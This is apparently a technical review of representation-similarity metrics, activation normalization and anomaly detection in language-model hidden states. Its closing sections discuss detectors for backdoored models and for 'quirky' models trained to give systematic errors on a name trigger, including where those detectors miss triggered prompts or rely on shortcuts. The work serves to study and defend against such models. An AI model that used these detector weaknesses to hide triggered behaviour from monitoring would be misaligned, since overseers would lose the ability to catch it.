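| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
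| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global scores lost much of their trend, but the neighbour scores kept theirs. A version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close inputs showed no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" revision, in which models come to agree on which inputs are close, but not on how close they are.

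All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of score, and only the rise in global similarity with ability weakened. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but its size depends on the choice of models. On a subset of 48 pairs, it was 0.31 for the same score (under its older name, the RV coefficient). Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation. They add that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence but cannot prove convergence.

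### Three replies and a different kind of comparison

The neighbourhoods that still match after calibration may not be very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of a small and varied collection, where the nearest caption to a picture of a car may be the only other one about a vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when they scaled the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection. For pairs of models for the same kind of data, it stayed stable even with a fixed number of neighbours. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. Agreement also rose much less with language ability when the collection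 had a million items.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the revision contrasts two measures that differ in two ways at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all inputs. The share of links that two models had in common rose with ability even after calibration, which suggests that global structure also converges if exact distances are ignored. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend flattened. This flattening is almost inevitable in their strictest setting, where a 1% mismatch in length reduces a link's weight to practically zero.

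Shi and colleagues doubt that a spanning tree is a global measure. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their data these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the score based on each input's single nearest neighbour.

They also question the calibration of CKA. The threshold for a best-layer score follows the layer pair with the highest baseline, which need not be the pair with the best match. For example, suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, while a large model's best CKA is 0.55 but one of its other layers spreads over so many directions that the threshold is 0.40. Calibration turns these into 0.375 and 0.25, so the large model now looks less similar, even if the baseline of its best-matching layer is no higher than the small model's. Shi and colleagues measured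 the correlation between model size and best-layer CKA in four families:

| Language models | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their evidence for convergence is also weak, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The two groups also differ on debiased CKA, where calibration removed the whole trend in Gröger and colleagues' data but changed it by at most 0.06 in any of these four families. This may be partly because one group correlated scores across all model pairs and the other within families.

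A less prominent result from Shi and colleagues shows how much extreme activations can matter. The original test clips the largest activations and then scales each hidden state to length 1. With clipping, the trends in BLOOMZ at middle depth, after subtracting the chance level, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The routine choice to clip a few large values therefore reversed the conclusion for both the global score (CKA) and the local one (mutual nearest neighbours).

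In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models using a form of RSA that let them vary the weight of close and distant pairs of sentences. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 when they kept just the closest neighbours. This is compatible with the Aristotelian revision, although it looks like the opposite, because the revision concerns how agreement changes with ability rather than how high it is. Part of the gap may also come from the narrow range of distances among close neighbours, where a little noise can change their order.

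### Does one model derive from another?

REEF tests whether a model released as new is a fine-tuned copy of another developer's model. It gives both models the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, records the last token's hidden state at layer 18 and computes the CKA between the two sets of states. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

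The paper tested this idea on seven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none of which derives from another. Even with debiased CKA, all 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Chance scores for 200 inputs typically stay within about 0.007 of zero, so even the lowest score is more than 80 times as far from zero. A shuffling test would correctly find a relationship in every pair, because the models were given the same questions and had learned from similar text, even though none is a copy of another.

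When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so a large part of the similarity is present without training. It probably comes from the prompts, because two questions that share many words produce similar hidden states even in a random network.

They then applied REEF's own settings to 14 models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each of the seven:

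| Average score | Unrelated models | Base model and its own tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.646 | 0.801 |

Debiasing lowers both averages but doesn't separate the groups. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a debiased CKA of 0.674 with its tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model it was not derived from. The two base models come from the same developer and may share training data, which makes this a hard case, but people would want an answer in cases like this.

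A claim of descent therefore needs to be tested against scores, measured on the same prompts, between the original and many models known to be independent of it, preferably of similar size, age and training data. If the suspect is independent too and otherwise comparable to 19 such models, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. This comparison can also show that a score cannot settle the question. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, no CKA cut-off would accept its own tuned version and reject the other model. Claims that an input or a model is abnormal need the same kind of comparison, because almost anything looks related, or unusual, next to shuffled data.

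### Similar representations, different reasoning

Even similarity well above a proper baseline would not show that two models solve problems the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. CKA was also higher on hard problems, which at most four models solved (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

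These are ordinary CKA scores, so the number of problems affects them. The hard and easy groups contain 201 and 224 problems, which is close enough for a fair comparison. The paper also reports 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with five inputs even unrelated models can score close to 1. Comparing pairs that gave the same answer (0.906) with pairs that gave different answers (0.951) has a similar weakness, because the number of problems varies between the groups.

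The result for untrained models is harder to explain. Here random networks were more alike than trained ones (ordinary CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), whereas the provenance study, which used debiased CKA, found trained networks more alike. The bias of ordinary CKA may account for some of this difference, but random networks also scored higher on mutual nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), for which the chance level is only 0.006 with five neighbours among 800 problems. The two studies used different prompts and models, and whether training makes language models more alike internally may depend on both.

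Evidence that does not rely on CKA also suggests that models make little use of some of what they share. A probe trained to predict from one model's hidden states whether its answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a second test on problems that most models solved.

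## Which normalization repairs which distortion?

A null baseline shows whether a similarity score is higher than chance, but not whether one token or one channel is responsible for it. To rule that out, researchers leave out tokens, subtract a mean or rescale the activations before computing the score. No single operation corrects every distortion, and most can also erase a real difference between two models.

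### What each operation removes

In the table, a spike is again the hidden state of a token with massive activations.

| Operation | Removes | Can destroy | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out spike tokens | the spikes | a real difference, if only one model has spikes | outlier dimensions, shared offset, overall scale |
| Centring | an offset that all tokens share | a difference between the models' averages | channels with large variance, most of a spike, overall scale |
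| Token normalization | overall scale, the extra length of a spike | information in the length | shared offset, outlier dimensions |
| Z-scoring | offsets and unequal variances of single channels | the relative importance of channels | correlations between channels, very rare spikes |
| Clipping | the size of extreme activations | the size of informative large values | moderate offsets, a spike that is spread over many channels |
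| Removing top components | the directions with the most variance | anything else along those directions | overall scale, uneven variance in the other directions |
| Whitening | scale, correlations, all differences in variance | the distinction between strong directions and noise | very rare spikes |
| Reading after a normalization layer | overall scale, differences in length between tokens | information in the length, channels with small gains | outlier dimensions, the direction of a spike |

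Leaving out tokens is the most selective operation, but only if it catches every spike. Dropping position 0 misses most of the problem in Pythia and Qwen. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first entry of every token sequence in Gemma-2-2B, the top component's share of the variance fell only from 77% to 67%. When they dropped the tokenizer's special tokens, it fell to 15%. Padding may explain the difference, because if a program pads short texts on the left, the first entry is filler and the BOS marker comes later.

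A cutoff on length needs checking at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, a cutoff of 20 times the median length worked as well as one of 5 times at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 times removed no tokens, and the top component still accounted for 75% of the variance.

Excluding position 0 may repair one statistic but not another. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first averaged all tokens and found a cosine similarity near 1.000 for almost any pair of words, so the study left out position 0. Even then, CKA between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base was only about 0.01, while CKA between untrained copies of the same two models was about 0.81. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large channels. The small sample probably matters too, because the comparison used at most 48 words. For that many inputs,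 the chance-level formula for CKA gives about 0.02 if each model's variance lies along one direction, and up to 1 if it spreads evenly, so both scores could be close to chance. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores were higher for the trained pair (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained pair (about 0.05), as expected.

Centring corrects a shared offset. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from the output head, whose matrix has one row per vocabulary entry. In three models, the average row pointed almost exactly along the matrix's top singular vector, and subtracting that average row removed a positive floor in the rows' cosine similarities. But centring each model separately also removes any difference between the models' averages, so it would erase the average difference that revealed a fine-tune's topic in the example described earlier.

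Matching overall scale does not remove a spike. Delisle and Tan showed this by training crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two sets of activations, on a half-trained and a fully trained Pythia-1.4B. They trained each crosscoder three times and checked how many of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run. Only 2.7% did, and scaling each set separately changed that to 2.0%. Removing each set's top component raised it to 93%.

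Z-scoring helps most when activations are compared with a fixed measure, such as cosine similarity, that can't learn to shrink large channels. For example, it brought cosine scores closer to human similarity judgements. Trained classifiers can learn to shrink those channels themselves, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) found virtually identical results when it trained classifiers on hidden states with and without z-scoring.

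### Clipping, removing components and whitening

Huh and colleagues clipped activations above the 95th percentile before scoring the agreement between vision and language models, citing the known outliers in transformers. This affects far more activations than removing only the massive ones. It changes about 200 of the 4,096 activations in a typical wide hidden state, whereas a whole text may contain only four massive activations. Koepke and colleagues kept a clipping step when they repeated the test on larger collections. The step is easy to overlook in a description of the method, but leaving it out reversed the trends for the BLOOMZ family in the calibration study by Shi and colleagues.

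Clipping also leaves much of a shared offset in place. If a researcher clips the earlier example vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) at 3, they become (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is still 0.9. The other channels affect the similarity more than before, but the shared channel still dominates it.

Removing the top component seems to do little harm if the question is what a text is about. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on eight models, and removing the component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers given only that component reached 38% to 40% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Removing it did make other properties harder to predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear regression on the full hidden states explained 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, but only 19% without the top component.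 This component mainly separates the BOS marker from everything else, and the first word of a text is hard to predict, so the regression probably lost a simple cue. In Gemma-2-9B, the explained variation in token position fell from 97% to 68%.

These figures are only for recorded activations. Fixing the same component at its average while Qwen-2.5-7B was running raised the model's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

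Whitening goes furthest, and it needs far more inputs than channels. With $X_c=USV^{\top}$, the whitened data are $\sqrt n\,U$ up to a rotation. If there are no more inputs than channels and the data have full rank, then

$$UU^{\top}=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and every pair of inputs ends up at the same distance, $\sqrt{2n}$. All information about which inputs resemble each other is gone. With more data the effect is milder, but whitening still enlarges directions that contain mostly noise. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened hidden states of Llama-2-7B to choose training examples, and tried keeping between 128 and all 4,096 dimensions. The best results came from keeping 768.

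Whitening also removes the original length as a signal. In a model with 124 million parameters, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) found small differences in raw length between types of false answer and almost none after whitening. The whitened length is still useful because it is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

### Reading the state where the model reads it

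A hidden state can look unreadable because someone recorded it before a normalization layer. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured how often a simple readout could recover the original token. Applying the model's own final normalization before the readout improved recovery by 21 percentage points at layer 5 and by 38 points after the last block. The states were the same either way, so the poor scores did not mean that the token information was missing.

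Dividing each hidden state by its root mean square omits the learned gains, so it is not quite equivalent to applying the model's final normalization. The final normalization is the wrong choice for a question about a middle layer, because the next block applies its own normalization.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 at ordinary tokens, and a 100-token text contains one spike of 2,600 in that channel. Including the spike in the channel's statistics raises the mean to 26 and the standard deviation to about 259.

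| Activation | Z-score, spike included in the statistics | Z-score, spike left out of the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.102 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.099 | 1 |
| 2,600 | 9.95 | 8,667 |

When the spike is included in the statistics, two ordinary tokens that should be 2 units apart are 0.002 apart, so the channel contributes practically nothing to any comparison between them. If the spike is left out of the statistics but kept in the data, its z-score of 8,667 would dominate everything, so it has to be removed from both. Delisle and Tan ran into the second problem when they trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 without the longest hidden states. Its error was 9% of the variance on ordinary tokens but 3.5 times the variance on all tokens.

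How much harm the spike does depends on the coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, it sits mainly in two of the 4,096 channels, so careless z-scoring flattens those two and leaves the rest usable. A rotated version of the model gives the same answers but can have the same spike spread over all channels, at about 48 in each. If ordinary activations are around 0.4, every channel then has a standard deviation of about 4.8 in a 100-token text. Z-scoring fails in this case because the spike still holds 99% of the total variance afterward.

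Whether to centre before or after token normalization depends on which distortion is present. Suppose an outlier dimension is always 50, and the rest of the activation vector has length 10 for one token and 40 for another. Centring first removes the 50 from both. Dividing each vector by its length first turns the 50 into 0.98 for the first token and 0.78 for the second, and centring can't fully remove a value that varies between tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also argues for centring before length normalization, though for the vectors of the output head.

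Centring the data before removing spikes gives every ordinary token a reversed copy of part of the spike, as in Eliasof's check. This may explain a result from Delisle and Tan, who centred activations with the spikes included and then divided by length. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoder's error outside the top component rose from 32% to 47%. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, where spikes dominate less, the error barely changed.

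We can avoid both problems by leaving out the spikes first, then centring on the mean of the remaining tokens, and only then dividing by length or z-scoring. Removing components or whitening comes last, because both depend on the variances that the earlier steps change.

### A test on sixteen models

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, applied several of these remedies to one measurement in sixteen models. They averaged the hidden states of each of 10,000 web passages at every layer, then computed CKA between layers. Let $H_i$ be the matrix of these averages at layer $i$ of a model with $L$ layers. The effective depth is 1 divided by the mean CKA over all $L^2$ pairs of layers, with each layer also paired with itself:

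$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)} .$$

The effective depth equals 1 if all layers are identical and $L$ if they have nothing in common. Real models can't come near $L$, because each layer only adds to a running sum. Even if the additions were equally large and entirely unrelated, the effective depth would be $2L/(L+1)$, just under 2. The study reports how far each model falls below this reference. A positive gap means the layers are more alike than they would be with unrelated additions.

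| Model | Gap, no correction | Position 1 only | Token normalization | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | −17.0% | 41.6% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 33.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 41.2% | 34.5% | 41.1% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 16.4% | 44.3% | 39.2% | 35.5% |
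| Pythia-70M | 28.3% | −6.5% | 30.1% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Without correction, Gemma-3-12b was the only model above the reference, with a gap of −17.6% in the main measurement and −17.0% in the run with the controls. Every control moved it below the reference, to a gap between +27% and +42%. A few long hidden states caused the raw result, but a researcher who saw only that result might have looked for something unusual in how Gemma uses its layers.

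Token normalization also removed most of the differences between families. In the raw data, Llama and Mistral were only about half as far below the reference as OLMo-2 and Qwen3.5. After normalization, all four families were between 40% and 45% below it. Across all sixteen models, the gaps ranged from −17% to 44% before normalization and from 30% to 45% after. Gahtan and colleagues describe the gap as clustering by family, but much of that clustering seems to come from token lengths.

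All sixteen models were still below the reference after token normalization and after removal of the top component, so the general conclusion held. But it is only weak evidence about what models learn, because untrained networks are below the reference too. The study's figures for random weights work out to a gap of about 43% for Llama-3.1-8B and 23% for Qwen3.5-4B.

The controls disagreed most where one of them, "first non-BOS", measured something different. It uses only position 1, though its name suggests an average over everything except the marker. At that position a model has read only two tokens, so the 10,000 hidden states reflect how passages begin, not what they contain. This probably explains why Qwen3.5-9B dropped to 16% and Pythia-70M rose above the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the move from 24% to 41% is more trustworthy because token normalization gave the same result. The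 study does not include the more direct test, an average over all tokens except position 0.

Removing one component is not always enough. In Gemma-3-27B, a later addition to the study, the gap was −8% with no correction, 3% after removing the top component and 28% after removing the top three. Small differences between controls deserve little weight, since the study reports two figures for Gemma-3-12B at position 1, 41.6% and 35.3%.

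The size of the first-token spike poorly predicted how much token normalization would change a result. The first token's hidden state reached 310 times the ordinary length in Llama-3.1-8B and only 11 times in Gemma-3-12b, yet normalization shifted Llama's gap by 17 points and Gemma's by 51. Running the controls is therefore safer than using the spike's size to decide whether they are needed.

### What to match beforehand

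Normalization can't repair a comparison between rows that don't correspond. The comparison needs to use the same texts and the same BOS policy for both models, and take hidden states from matching places in the text. Chan and colleagues point out that cutting two token sequences to equal length gives matrices of the same size but doesn't make their rows correspond. If only one tokenizer splits an early word in two, every later row is off by one.

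Two methods work well for matching tokens. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) cuts each text only where all the tokenizers have a boundary and records the last token before each cut. For models added later, at least 99.8% of the cuts were also token boundaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken step through both token sequences in parallel and join tokens until the text agrees, for example matching "1989" in one model to "198" and "9" in the other. They keep the last hidden state of each group, because by then both models have read the same characters. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 texts, and most failures were chats with emoji or unusual punctuation.

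Layers need matching by relative depth, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but early in an 80-layer one. Kim and colleagues take activations from every model at half its depth, then z-score and whiten each model's activations separately before training probes that work on all the models. Half depth is only a convention, and in a model that mixes full and linear attention it may fall right before a full-attention layer, where extreme activations peak. It therefore makes sense to repeat the comparison a layer or two away.

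Pooling has to match as well, because it can affect whether a comparison shows strong agreement. Huh and colleagues found strong agreement between language and vision models when they averaged over all of a caption's tokens, but not when they used only the last token.

Numerical precision matters because extreme and ordinary activations differ so much in size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 2,048 and 4,096 are 16 apart. Rounding can therefore change LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, 2,622, by up to 8, which is 40 times the size of an ordinary activation. Sums of squares can also lose small terms. The square of 2,622 is about 6.9 million, where 32-bit numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding the square of an ordinary activation, 0.04, leaves the total unchanged, however many times it is added. Gahtan and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16 but computed CKA with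 64-bit numbers, which avoids losing small terms from the sums but can't undo rounding inside the model.

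## When does an anomaly score mean the same thing in two models?

After matching texts, layers and normalization, an auditor still has to decide what score is too unusual. Suppose a prompt scores 64 in one model and 85 in another. The higher score could be a warning, or it could be ordinary for a wider model. The comparison needed depends on the kind of audit. An input audit checks for unusual inputs to one model and can use that model's own reference set, while a model audit checks for an unusual model and needs other models for comparison.

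### A distance that ignores the choice of coordinates

The standard score for input audits is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean and $C$ the covariance of the hidden states in the reference set. The squared distance of a new hidden state $x$ is

$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, then adds up the results. A deviation of 10 adds 0.01 if the standard deviation is 100, and 100 if it is 1. An outlier dimension therefore counts no more than any other channel.

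The distance also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If every hidden state $x$ becomes $Ax+b$, the mean becomes $A\mu+b$ and the covariance becomes $ACA^{\top}$, so the new squared distance is

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}A^{\top}\bigl(ACA^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}A(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}C^{-1}A^{-1}A(x-\mu)=D^2(x).$$

An input gets exactly the same anomaly score in two versions of a model if the only difference between them is that the residual stream has been rotated, multiplied by a constant, or both.

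### Too few reference inputs

The proof requires $C$ to be invertible, and in practice it often isn't. With $n$ reference inputs, the covariance has a rank of at most $n-1$. If an auditor has 200 prompts and a model with 4,096 channels, at least 3,897 directions have no measured variance, and any deviation along them would count as infinitely unusual. Ignoring those directions doesn't help much, because if the 200 hidden states are linearly independent, they all have a squared distance of exactly 199 from the mean. Whitening similarly puts all inputs at the same distance from each other.

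One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. The simplest version adds a fixed $\lambda I$ to $C$. When the stream is multiplied by $c$, the score becomes

$$c^2(x-\mu)^{\top}\bigl(c^2C+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Bigl(C+\tfrac{\lambda}{c^2}I\Bigr)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

so it depends on the arbitrary scale again. The common method by Ledoit and Wolf uses $(1-\lambda)C+\lambda\bar v I$ instead, where $\bar v$ is the average variance of the channels. This cancels the overall scale, but one large channel can still distort the result. Suppose 4,095 channels have a variance of 0.16 and one has a variance of 10,000. The average is then 2.6, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the score treats the ordinary channels as if their variance were 0.40. An anomaly in those channels adds only 40% of what it should.

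Another remedy is to keep only the diagonal of $C$, which means z-scoring each channel and measuring the length of the result. This needs far fewer inputs but depends on the axes. For example, suppose two channels each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and an input deviates from the mean by (1, −1). The two channels almost always move together, so this deviation is very unusual, and the full squared distance is 20. The diagonal version gives only 2. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees removes the correlation, and the diagonal version then also gives 20, although the model's answers are the same.

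| Version of the score | Multiply the stream by a constant | Rotate it | Rescale single channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Fixed $\lambda I$ added | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Diagonal only | unchanged | changes | unchanged |

### Wider models score higher

Even the full Mahalanobis distance has no common unit across models. For ordinary inputs, its expected square is

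$$\mathbb{E}\,D^2=\mathrm{tr}\bigl(C^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}]\bigr)=\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}C)=d,$$

the number of channels. A typical distance is therefore about 64 in a model with 4,096 channels and 85 in one with 7,168. If the hidden states are normally distributed, the distance varies by only about 0.7 around these values, so a threshold of 75 would flag almost nothing in the narrower model and almost everything in the wider one.

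Dividing the squared score by the model's width corrects its average but not its spread. For the diagonal version, the squared score of normally distributed data has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio of the z-scored channels. This is 32% in a model with a PR of 20 and 3% in one with a PR of 2,000. A squared score 20% above the average would therefore be ordinary in the first model but more than six standard deviations above the average in the second.

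The estimate of $C$ adds a width effect of its own. Within the reference set, the average squared distance is exactly $d$, because the covariance was fitted to those inputs. For a new ordinary input from normally distributed data it is

$$d\cdot\frac{n+1}{n-d-2}.$$

With 10,000 reference inputs, the score is about 6,900 for a model with 4,096 channels and 25,300 for one with 7,168. The wider model has 1.75 times as many channels but 3.6 times the score.

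### Ranks and false-alarm rates

The way around all of this is to stop reading the score as a distance and ask how many ordinary inputs score as high. The auditor sets aside $m$ reference inputs, fits the mean and covariance on the others, and computes

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{held-out scores}\ge D(x)\}}{m+1},$$

the same count that calibrates similarity scores by shuffling. A $p$ of 0.01 means that about 1% of ordinary inputs would score this high, in a model of any width. Flagging inputs with $p\le0.01$ gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and the share of real anomalies caught at that rate can be compared between models. This needs enough data, since 99 held-out inputs are the minimum for a 1% threshold and 999 for 0.1%.

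Many papers report the AUROC instead, which also depends only on the order of the scores. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, say they use it to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. But detectors with equal AUROCs can catch very different shares of anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that in one model half of the anomalies score above every normal input, and the other half have the same score distribution as normal inputs. The AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold with 1% false alarms catches about half of the anomalies. Suppose that in another model the anomalies score slightly higher than normal inputs on average, and the scores of both groups follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance. If the AUROC is again 0.75, a threshold with 1% false alarms catches about 9% of the anomalies.

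A rank is also only as reliable as its reference set. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector fitted to easy questions may flag hard ones as anomalous.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Mallen and colleagues built models for testing such detectors. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They fitted the detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. A probe at each layer reduced the hidden state to one number, and the detector computed the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers rather than from the raw hidden states. There were at most a few dozen numbers, so a modest reference set was enough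 to estimate the covariance. The detector's AUROC was 0.95.

The names in the prompts may explain part of that success. Every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could flag a prompt because the name was missing, without picking up any change in how the model reasoned. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each character and tested on names that were not used to fit the detector. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, using more names made detection no easier on any dataset except modular addition, and often made it much harder.

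On raw activations, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 in Mistral 7B and 0.741 in Llama 3.1 8B. It would be easy to conclude that anomalies are harder to see in Llama. Johnston and colleagues' results by dataset, averaged over all their detectors, suggest something else:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
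| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On arithmetic, detection works slightly better on Llama than on the other model, averaging 0.92 against 0.90. Llama's lower overall average comes entirely from the other five datasets, where detection averages 0.50, no better than guessing. On three of them (sentence relations, hemispheres and science questions), Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. City populations is the clearest case of a real difference, but the dataset is unusual because nearly all of Alice's easy questions have the answer "true" and all her hard ones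 "false". An auditor therefore has to check that both models show the behaviour before comparing detection rates.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with other activation-based scores made little difference. The Mahalanobis results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The separation between the two groups of activations mattered more. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between the groups' means by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change the ratio, but an outlier dimension can inflate the variance and lower the ratio, making the groups look less separated than they are.

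### A detector that reads every layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, propose a detector that avoids several of these problems. It calibrates on 200 ordinary prompts and then scores each new prompt before the model writes anything:

1. At the last token, compute what each layer adds, $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$.
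2. Measure how unusual each addition is with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, $s_\ell=\lVert(\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell\rVert$.
3. Z-score each layer's result, $z_\ell=(s_\ell-\bar s_\ell)/\hat\sigma_\ell$.
4. Combine the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, $D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^{\top}P(z-\bar z)}$, where $P$ is the inverse of a covariance estimated by Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. Flag the prompt if $D$ exceeds the threshold.

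Step 2 cancels the overall scale, and step 3 removes the effect of width. The covariance in step 4 covers only 28 to 48 layers, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate it. Step 2 still depends on the choice of axes, so a rotated copy of a model could get different scores. The final score also depends on depth, because its expected square is roughly the number of layers.

Each model therefore needs its own threshold. To set it, Min and colleagues score each calibration prompt with a covariance fitted to the other 199, then choose the value that 10% of the prompts exceed. They tested the detector on four models, each with 14 backdoored versions:

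| Model | Layers | Ordinary prompts flagged | Triggered prompts missed | Missed, with excluded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 14.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 15.7% | 1.3% | 6.8% |

All four false-alarm rates exceed the 10% target. With 200 prompts, chance would move a single threshold's rate by about 2 percentage points, but it would not usually push four averages in the same direction. One possible cause is that the means and standard deviations in step 2 include the prompt being scored, while the covariance in step 4 leaves it out. Including it makes calibration prompts look slightly too ordinary. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 channels, a new prompt's typical layer score would be 64.6 instead of 64. That shift is nearly as large as the usual variation between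 prompts if the channels are independent, but negligible if they are strongly correlated. Another possible cause is that the test prompts differed from the calibration prompts.

Llama-3-8B has the fewest false alarms and the most misses, so some of those misses may only reflect a stricter threshold. A fair comparison would adjust all four thresholds until each model flagged the same share of new ordinary prompts.

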